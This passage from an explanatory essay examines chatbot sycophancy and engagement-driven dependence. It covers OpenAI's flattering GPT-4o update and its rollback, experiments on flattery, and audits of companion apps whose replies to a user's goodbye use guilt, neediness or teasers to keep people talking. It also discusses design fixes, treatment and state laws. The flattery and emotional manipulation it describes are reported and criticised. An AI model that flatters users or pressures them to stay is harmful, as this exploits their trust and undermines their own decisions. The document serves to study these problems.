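Users began complaining almost immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT said the idea "has potential." To limit the damage, OpenAI late on Sunday changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

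OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially judged that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So users' approval had influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it.

This is strong evidence that the mechanism exists. The detail about daily return comes from unnamed employees, but OpenAI itself says it released the update because of positive signals from people who had tried it. The evidence about dependence is much weaker, because HH was available for only a few days and neither account shows that anyone became unable to stop using it.

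The rollback also removed only some of the flattery. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, partly to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. Its flattery was less obvious than that of the version the public had mocked and rejected, and it was again the default for hundreds of millions of people.

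In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it checks only whether people still use the chatbot, it would count Owen as satisfied. Asking people after six months whether the chatbot has been good for them could expose a problem like his.

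### Do people prefer a chatbot that flatters them?

The HH test compared two products that may have differed in many ways, so it can't show that flattery brought people back. Experiments can better isolate the effect of flattery.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how sycophantic existing models were. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

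The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. They instructed one version to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the reverse (the instructions are in a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the agreeable version felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

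Those ratings of quality and intention to return resemble data that companies collect. A thumbs-up is a rougher measure of quality, and A/B tests measure how many users actually return. A developer who used either rating to train or choose a model would have picked the version that left people less willing to apologize.

But the comparison favored flattery. Few people would want to return to a chatbot that had just called them morally unacceptable, so the 13% could reflect dislike of the critical chatbot as much as liking for the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked only what people intended to do, and people often don't act on their intentions.

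Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral version of the chatbot, made by having the model strip validating language out of each reply in a second pass. In one experiment, 500 people had a short chat with each of three unlabelled versions (flattering, neutral and challenging) and chose which they would most like to continue with. The flattering one was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third or so expected if people had no preference. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

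That makes it harder to argue that people return to flattery because it helps them more. However, 45.4% preferred something else, after only three exchanges with each version.

In a longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, many involving a choice that was probably unwise, such as neglecting sleep. People with the flattering version felt better after each conversation than those with the neutral one. But they reported being less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they didn't spend less time with others. They were also closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family.

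These effects are small, and the researchers found no difference in overall emotional well-being. The trial also can't show whether flattery brings people back of their own accord, because everyone earned a bonus for finishing. People dropped out at similar rates whichever version they had.

Kirk and colleagues' participants enjoyed the friendlier versions less over the month and felt less understood, even as their attachment grew. But Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt more understood by the flattering version as the weeks went by. Perhaps people tire of a chatbot that acts fond of them sooner than of one that agrees with them.

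Knowing about flattery may not protect anyone. Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the study by Cheng and colleagues, told Stanford (2026) that users know models flatter them. Yet the study's participants called the agreeable version "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Hailey had the same difficulty when she asked ChatGPT whether it meant what it said.

### Replies to a goodbye

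Flattery makes a conversation pleasant. Some companion chatbots also make it awkward to leave.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and checked the replies for attempts to make the user feel guilty, curious or unable to go. They found such attempts in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The sixth app, Flourish, which offers support with well-being, produced none. The reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to about 31%.

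To see whether such replies work, they had 1,161 adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could either leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table puts the two together:

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Likelihood of quitting the app (0 to 100) |
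|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues say the tactics raised engagement by up to 14 times, but it started very low. The most effective tactic kept people in the chat for about a minute and a half, and most of those who replied to any of the tactics were still trying to leave. In a sample of 250 such conversations, 75% of people repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it. One of the less polite users wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

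People who heard that Jessie had one more thing to say stayed out of curiosity, and the pushier replies made some people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. A company that counted messages would have recorded both reactions as engagement.

The last column matters because it affects which tactics a developer would keep. A developer who tried all five and watched for people quitting would probably drop the arm-grabbing and the neediness. Hinting at one more thing kept people longest, and it made them no more likely to want to quit than a neutral goodbye did. It worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

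A minute and a half is far from compulsive use, but it could matter more to someone like Colin, who may say goodbye at one o'clock and again at two. De Freitas and colleagues looked at conversations with three chatbots, including Flourish, and found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the chatbot. The rate rose above half in some of the longest conversations. If an app responds to goodbyes with a hook, the people who talk longest will see it most often.

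*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) offers a theory of why a needy chatbot might be especially hard to leave. People seek comfort from those they are attached to and feel moved to look after someone who seems distressed. A companion that begs the user to stay draws on both tendencies, so leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help.

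The Jessie experiment offers little support for this. The line about existing only for the user gained the fewest extra messages of the five, and guilt didn't explain any of the effects. De Freitas could reply that nobody gets attached to Jessie in 15 minutes, and the theory predicts that such pleas will work better on people who already have a bond. An experiment with long-term users of companion apps could settle the question.

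### Jealousy, reassurance and paywalls

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, published in September 2026, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Most participants used companion apps, but some had formed the relationship with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

Several people described looking after the chatbot. One woman's companion asked every morning whether she really loved him, and wouldn't believe her however often she swore she did. A man told his companion he was tired of studying. It answered that this had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up comforting it. Another woman planned to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything."

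Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns. They define these as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that people serve the product's interests instead of their own. The idea extends that of "deceptive patterns", or dark patterns, which designers have long used to push people into purchases, for example with a button that makes them feel bad for declining an offer. A companion chatbot can apply that pressure through the user's relationship with it, so that giving in feels kind.

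In one case, the company stood to make money when a user argued with its chatbot. A 23-year-old woman said that her AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and that she then had to win him back. Her app limited the number of free messages she could send each day. "But when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and after that she had to pay.

The definition is useful but hard to apply from outside. Asking someone how their day went after they mention a bad one is good manners, but Chen and Hiniker list constant follow-up questions among the behaviours that keep users from leaving. Some participants also welcomed behaviours that others resented. One thought $40 was well worth it for a companion that seemed to share his experience of being autistic, because it helped his mental health. The study shows that these behaviours occur and how they feel to users, but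 it can't show how often they occur, because its participants were 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online.

### Deliberate design and unintended selection

Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users." This claim goes further than their evidence, because they saw the chatbots' messages but not the companies' instructions, training data or test results. The farewell audit has the same limitation.

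A clingy reply could have several origins. An employee might have told the chatbot to keep people talking. A user might have written the character that way, as on Character.AI, where one participant's possessive boyfriend was a chatbot that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book. The model might have learned it from human writing, which is full of lovers who beg each other to stay. Or the behavior might have been unplanned and survived because versions of the chatbot that showed it kept more users.

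The apps' results don't fit any of these neatly. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but it differs from the others in purpose, ownership and income, any of which could be the reason. Chai's result is harder to explain by engagement alone. Its developers had published a method for making conversations longer, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that produced any. The method may have changed by 2025, or it may have lengthened conversations without affecting how they ended.

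The fix depends on how the behaviour arose. Deleting an instruction to make users feel guilty should help if someone wrote one, but if the behaviour came from selection, removing it may not be enough, because the next round of testing could favour something similar.

OpenAI's case falls between the two. There is no sign that anyone meant to make HH flatter users, so the training looks like a mistake. The release was more deliberate, since managers had heard that something was wrong and relied on the metrics anyway. When a company keeps relying on the same metrics after a warning, the result gets harder to call unintended.

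### Objections from usefulness, money and convenience

OpenAI has a reasonable defence of counting return visits. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." In the invented example, 590 of version B's 620 returning users do come back because they find it useful. Ruth goes back to her chatbot every morning because it helps her write payroll software. Return visits are therefore good evidence about whether a product works. But a small difference in return visits between two versions may come mainly from the other 30 users, and aiming for "healthy" engagement doesn't help unless the company can tell the two groups apart.

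Users also punish excess. They mocked HH, and they said they would quit an app whose companion grabbed their arm. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that people became less attached when a chatbot was too effusive. This limits how far selection can go, but the limit depends on what people notice. GG outlasted HH, and users did not punish Jessie for hinting at one more thing to say.

A better objection is that a company charging a flat subscription can lose money on heavy users, because each reply costs it something to produce. Suppose, using invented figures, that a subscription costs $20 a month and a reply costs one cent. Someone who sends ten messages a day costs the company $3 a month, leaving it with $17. Colin, who sends 150 a night, costs it $45, so it loses $25 a month on him and would benefit if he sent fewer messages.

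That weakens the idea that every chatbot company profits from late-night use. But a company still earns subscription fees from customers who can't bring themselves to cancel, however little they type. Companies that need investors also have reasons to want more users, even if they lose money on them. In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That measure counts people rather than hours, so Owen's hour at midnight adds as much to it as Colin's whole night.

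Advertising can turn heavy users from a chatbot company's worst customers into some of its best. If ads brought in two cents per reply in the same example, Colin's 4,500 messages a month would earn the company $45 after costs, and the moderate user's 300 would earn $3. Charging for extra messages has a similar effect. When De Freitas and colleagues did their audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed ads, and every app except Flourish sold premium features. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the most manipulative farewells, which fits the incentive, but Chai had fewer than Replika and Character.AI, which the researchers didn't list as carrying ads. Five apps are too few to show a pattern.

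The last objection is that people can come to rely on a chatbot without any of this. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with work, study or planning and drifted into personal matters without noticing. "I actually don't remember how I got started," one said. Some had lost their insurance or couldn't afford a therapist (one couldn't pay $200), and others didn't want to wear out their friends. One person, who worked remotely and had few contacts, used Claude as a "pseudo friend."

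The paper's title attributes the problem to engagement optimisation, and the researchers think that constant validation and the lack of natural stopping points deepened people's reliance. But interviews with users can't show how companies trained the models, and much of what these people describe would be true of any cheap, patient program that answers at once. For example, Colin could still use a chatbot at three in the morning if a charity ran it and never counted its visitors.

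HH's users came back more often than users of the version it replaced, although HH was neither cheaper nor available for more hours. Convenience probably explains much of why people start to rely on chatbots and some of why they continue, but it doesn't explain why one version of the same chatbot draws people back more than another.

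## What can be done about it?

If one version of a chatbot can draw people back more than another, a company should also be able to build one that is easier to leave. It is harder to find out whether that helps anyone. A company can count how often its chatbot gives a lonely user a good answer, but the answer only matters if the user then sleeps, sees friends or manages to stop. Most of the evidence so far is about the chatbot's answers rather than what users do afterwards.

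### Better replies

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond differently to signs of emotional reliance. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's. In one example from OpenAI, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them," and asks what makes it easier to talk to. The reply is kind, but the question gives the person a reason to keep typing.

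OpenAI measured the change in three ways:

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test on over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesirable replies |
| OpenAI's estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of its policy |

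The automated test showed a much larger improvement than the clinicians found. Failures on the test fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, compared with a drop of 42% in the clinicians' assessments. The gap is odd because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse on emotional reliance than the test's baseline, the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians may have judged harder conversations or applied stricter standards. But OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to follow the guides without improving as much by a psychologist's standards.

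The clinicians didn't always agree with each other either. Across all the mental health topics, they reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. If they called half the replies undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, which would put the clinicians about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A score of 97% therefore means that ChatGPT's replies nearly always fit OpenAI's view of a good reply, a view that some reasonable experts don't share.

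Outside researchers also found improvements, but with gaps in the areas most important for dependence. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its earlier research found that the new model did much better in simulated crises but still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford lab tested GPT-5 in October 2025, praised its advice but said it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

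None of these measurements followed users to see whether their lives improved.

### Break reminders, contacts and exits

ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) mentions these reminders but gives no figures on how many people then stop. The reminders would miss Owen, who talks for only an hour. Colin would see them, but they may not help him, because he already knows at two in the morning that he should be in bed.

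OpenAI could test fairly cheaply whether the reminders work by running an A/B test in which less use at night counts as success. It could show the reminders to a random half of the people in long sessions, then check whether that half stopped sooner and whether they were back ten minutes later. It could also ask some of them how they had slept.

Other features involve another person. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards, in August 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT would notify when the user "may need additional support." Owen has already tried something similar by giving his phone to his flatmate. A notification might help him if compulsive use triggered one, but the announcement doesn't specify whether it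 would.

Companion apps could make it easier to leave. In 2025, people who tried to delete a Character.AI account got a message warning that they would lose "the love that we shared," along with their chats and memories. One user, in a forum post that Shen and colleagues studied, called the message "weirdly manipulative" and worried about children reading it. A plain confirmation button would still prevent accidental deletions. The company could easily test the change by counting how many people who had asked to leave were still using the app a month later.

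### Safer but colder

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a safer ChatGPT model that gave less validation than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend.

In mid-October, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues." The company let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid," "quirky" or "friendly," and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. It said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being.

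That same month, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff that included a target of 5% more daily users. In August the company had written, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention."

The two statements can both be true, because OpenAI could reach the target by attracting new people without changing anything for existing users. But some safety work makes a target like that harder to reach. If a change helps Owen skip three nights a week, it lowers the average number of daily users, and a team that has to raise that number has a reason to undo the change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that anyone at OpenAI reversed a safeguard for this reason.

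Letting people choose a chatbot's personality leaves the decision to them, but those who most missed the old warmth are probably the most likely to choose the friendliest setting. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier versions left people sadder when the conversations ended and made no detectable difference to their mental health. That sadness is a small problem for most users but could matter more for someone already struggling to stop.

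Making every chatbot cold isn't a good solution either, because a lonely user who gets a lecture may switch to an app that doesn't lecture. A warmer chatbot also isn't always harder to leave. The Meta chatbot trained on users' heart reactions became more cheerful but asked fewer follow-up questions. A company could try to build a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to and says goodnight when users say they're going to bed. To know whether it had succeeded, the company would need to measure how easily people left as well as how much they liked the chatbot.

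### Watching for patterns

Because dependence builds up over weeks, a chatbot could respond to what a user does repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues recommend doing this with detectors, based on their list of reliance behaviours, that would trigger mild responses at first.

Suppose a woman asks a companion app every evening whether she is overthinking something her boyfriend said. After a week or so, the app could ask for her view before giving its own, or suggest several things he might have meant. If she started saying that only the app understood her, it could encourage her to talk to other people as well. If changes in the app's behaviour kept upsetting her, it could remind her that its memory and personality may change again.

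These responses seem sensible, but Nguyen and colleagues tested only how well language models detect the behaviours, so their study doesn't show whether the prompts would help. She might think for herself more, or just learn to type "I don't know" and wait for the answer. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the study's supervisors, sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being and could suggest that the company test the idea.

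Any such system has to analyse intimate conversations over a long period and keep some record of what it finds. A list of lonely users who can't stop using the chatbot would be very useful to a team trying to increase engagement. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this kind of reuse, and about safety monitoring turning into surveillance. They want companies to tell users what they monitor, give them some control over it, and collect as little data as possible.

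Detecting compulsive use may require less reading of people's conversations than detecting other problems does. A log of when Owen opened the app would show his repeated returns after midnight, without anyone reading his messages. But a nurse who works nights and chats on her breaks might have the same log. The app could ask, "Do you want help using this less?" The answer would reveal more than another month of monitoring, and it would take the nurse two seconds to give.

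When a problem is rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly people who don't have it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how precise their detector would be in ordinary use, where worrying behaviour is much less common than in their tests. They suggest requiring stronger evidence for more intrusive responses. A fairly uncertain signal could justify a question that invites reflection, but a company would need much stronger evidence to restrict someone's access or contact a third party, and an automated flag alone should never be enough for that. A false alarm can also do harm if it disrupts a relationship that was helping.

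### When a company takes the companion away

The most drastic safeguard is to change or remove the chatbot that people depend on. For example, Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom felt that their chatbot partner had rejected them.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who analysed 54,861 Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika, and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else."

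Some of the anger may have been about a worse product, so the researchers also looked for explicit expressions of loss, which rose after both updates. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed loss, and about 15% of the ChatGPT posts that did, also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope." These figures are based only on the words in the posts, and nobody assessed the people who wrote them. Upset users also have more reason to post than contented users, so the figures don't measure what share of all users grieved.

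OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's change came abruptly. The reaction to GPT-5 could have been smaller because users had warning, but it could equally have been because people are less attached to a general-purpose chatbot. The study can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's later retirement of GPT-4o. People who stayed with that model until the end were probably more attached to it than most, so the reaction to GPT-5 is a poor guide to theirs.

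*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of companion chatbots that companies had altered or shut down, or that users feared losing. People described crying, insomnia, confusion and something like bereavement, and some accused the developers of murder. They often felt unable to tell anyone, because others didn't take the loss seriously. The reports come mostly from interviews and online posts, not from diagnoses, and the review can't show that the changes caused the distress. It also included only papers that were free to read.

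How people coped is at least as relevant to treatment. Some tried to restore the old personality with carefully written prompts. Others saved their conversations and rebuilt the companion on another platform. A few avoided chatbots altogether, and some gradually spent more time with other people. So taking a chatbot away can end someone's dependence or just shift it to another company's app.

Alcívar Ponce and colleagues suggest that companies consider giving notice of major changes, letting people export their conversations and being clear about a product's limits. Notice seems hard to object to, but exports are more complicated. A grieving user may find comfort in the file, while someone trying to quit could use it to rebuild the companion. A company could wait a few weeks after the closure to offer the file, when the urge to rebuild might have weakened, but that would be cruel to users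 who wanted something to remember their companion by. None of the 14 studies tested which policy leaves people better off.

### Quitting and getting help

People who want to stop usually begin by deleting the app. Shen and colleagues found 79 Reddit entries in which people rated something they had tried. The most common strategies had quite different results:

| Strategy | Who tried it | How many found it helpful |
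|---|---|---|
| Cutting down or stopping, often by deleting the app or account | People with all types of use | 13 of 28 |
| Substitutes and hobbies, such as writing stories, drawing or gaming | People hooked on roleplay | 18 of 19 |
| Making real connections | People hooked on companionship | 4 of 4 |
| Making real connections | People hooked on roleplay | 0 of 3 |

Deleting a chatbot app doesn't remove the boredom or loneliness that the chatbot relieved. One person repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still couldn't stop. A substitute activity gives people another way to relieve those feelings. One user who had talked to fictional characters found that joining in with other fans helped with the urges. Another suggested choosing hobbies that suited the characters, such as cooking for someone whose stories featured chefs.

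For people who wanted company, spending time with other people worked better. The user who had moved away and gone for years with hardly any kindness eventually deleted the app for good. "What helped was reaching out to old friends," they wrote, adding that socialising more and making new friends helped too. Advice to do the same didn't help the three roleplayers, perhaps because they missed the story more than the company.

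That last comparison is based on seven people. If making connections worked equally well for both groups, a split this clean would occur by chance about once in 35 times. Shen and colleagues looked at several strategies and types of use, so they had several chances to find a striking pattern. People who had quit may also have been more eager to post about what worked, while others may have quit and left the forums without posting. The results are a good source of ideas for Owen but weak evidence that any of them will work.

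Clinicians can also borrow from the treatment of other compulsive behaviours. Shen and colleagues list four approaches that earlier research found useful:

- **Therapy** teaches people to cope with urges and change their habits.
- **Medication** can reduce cravings.
- **Monitoring** makes people accountable for their use, and has shown promise with smartphones.
- **Peer support** puts people in touch with others who have the same problem. It has helped with substance addictions, including in anonymous groups.

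For Owen, a therapist might begin with why he feels low at midnight and what else he could do then. Medication would make most sense if a doctor found he was depressed. His flatmate provided a form of monitoring, but it depended on the flatmate being willing to argue with him at twenty past twelve. A forum of people trying to quit could give him peer support, though he would still be on his phone at midnight.

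Someone who uses a chatbot for reassurance needs a different plan. In exposure and response prevention, the treatment for obsessive–compulsive disorder, asking the chatbot would count as a ritual to resist. An evening walk with friends would not address the problem if the person still asked the chatbot about a symptom on the way home. Hailey, who was afraid to write emails without ChatGPT, might write one short email a day without it and see what happened. Her boss had recommended it, so she would probably still use it at work, and a plan that required complete abstinence could fail right away.

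People who use chatbots for companionship don't always have to quit completely either. The man with five virtual lovers got better while still talking to two sisterly characters. But he may have improved for other reasons, and neither his case nor the forum posts had a comparison group. To show that a treatment for chatbot use works, researchers would have to randomly assign people to it and check months later whether they were sleeping, working and seeing friends.

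### What lawmakers have done

American states have done most of their work on chatbots in the past two years, and nearly all the rules that deal with long use or dependence protect only children. The three laws that matter most here differ considerably:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main rules relevant to long use or dependence |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In effect | Break reminders at least every three hours for known minors |
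| California, SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Yearly assessments of risks to children, and independent audits |
| New York, S9051B | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Bans simulated emotion, flattery and certain other features for under-18s |

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which could include a general-purpose chatbot. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours of continuing use that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

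An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It would also have applied the three-hour reminders to all users. Lawmakers dropped the first requirement before the bill passed, although it was the part aimed most directly at compulsive use.

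The reports required by SB 243 also won't show whether the reminders help. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they deal with users' suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report anything about dependence, long sessions or what happens after a reminder.

SB 1119 might fill some of that gap. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), it amends the section of the earlier law that contains the reminders and adds a separate chapter on children's safety. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that the package Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September includes limits on children's chatbot sessions. Operators must assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit, but the audit reports stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's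 *SB 1119* (2026). Parents and researchers might therefore not learn that an auditor had found a failed safeguard.

New York regulates chatbots' behaviour directly. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28 that prohibits a dozen kinds of feature when a companion chatbot talks to a child. These include suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child, flattering the child, and encouraging secrecy. The attorney general can sue, and a court could shut a chatbot down.

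The law also bans engagement optimisation that overrides safety guardrails, and it restricts chatbots' memory (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). A chatbot can't use what a child told it about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users leave, much like the behaviour De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps' farewells.

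New York's law fits the experiments best of the three, because it bans much of the chatbot behaviour that made participants in Kirk and colleagues' study more attached. But those participants were adults, and the friendlier versions didn't measurably harm their mental health. The law rests on the reasonable assumption that children are more vulnerable, but no one has yet shown that such a ban improves their lives.

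The law also has drawbacks. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, in which a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what the child told it. The forum also asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or illegal flattery. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could restrict tutoring tools and that its vague wording raises free speech concerns.

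Other states are following with narrower rules. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that 12 states had passed by September 2026. All 12 require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Ten also add protections for children, which generally include reasonable measures to prevent emotional dependency and manipulative engagement, such as offering points for use. Nine of the 12 laws take effect only in 2027, so it's too early to look for results.

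On October 14, 2026, eight states, including Iowa, Kansas and Arizona, sued OpenAI. They argue that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026) adds that the states accuse ChatGPT of fostering dangerous emotional dependencies. Many of their other claims concern self-harm, violence and bad medical advice. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. If the states win on the other claims alone, the courts may never decide whether encouraging dependence is unlawful.

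Colin is thirty-one and Owen is twenty, so almost none of this protects them. Both already know that they are talking to a machine, and these laws mainly entitle them to be told that.

### Adults' freedom to choose

Many people would say the law should leave Colin and Owen alone. Adults don't need permission to spend their evenings on model railways or to stay in unhappy marriages, and a relationship with a chatbot may be the best one available to them. Some OpenAI staff made this argument about Replika in 2020. De Freitas, who has criticised the way companion apps handle goodbyes, told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient.

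The objection is strong against rules based on how strange a relationship looks, since these could most harm people who have little other support. Rules for children can also restrict adults. Brinsa says New York's law will give every user the child's version until they prove they are an adult. A forty-year-old who likes her companion's affection may then have to identify herself to a company that already knows a lot about her private life.

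But the objection doesn't fit Owen well, because he decides to stop most weeks, and his flatmate held on to the phone because Owen had asked him to. Making it easier to stop would help Owen do what he has chosen. Removing tricks that work against people's decisions would help other users in the same way. When a user says goodnight and the chatbot tries to keep them talking, it interferes with their decision to stop.

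Owen also chooses to knock on the door at twenty past twelve, so a defender of free choice could ask why his earlier decision should count for more. One reason is that the next morning, when he is tired and ashamed, he still endorses the earlier decision but not the knocking. This won't settle every case, because someone might regret every late night and still think, on reflection, that the company was worth it.

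Companies could let users set their own limits instead of judging whose use is unhealthy. Owen could set the app to close at midnight, with any change to the setting taking effect only the next day. Ruth, who is happy with her eight hours of use at work, would never turn it on. Companies wouldn't need to detect unhealthy use or record what anyone had said. Owen could still download a different app, and companies would have to test whether people who used the setting slept any better.

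It would not help someone who is content with a dependence that worries other people. The housebound widow whose chatbot is her only confidant has never wanted to stop. As long as she understands that the company could change the chatbot or shut it down, the case for restricting her use is weak. A visit from a neighbour would probably help her more than a reminder to take a break.
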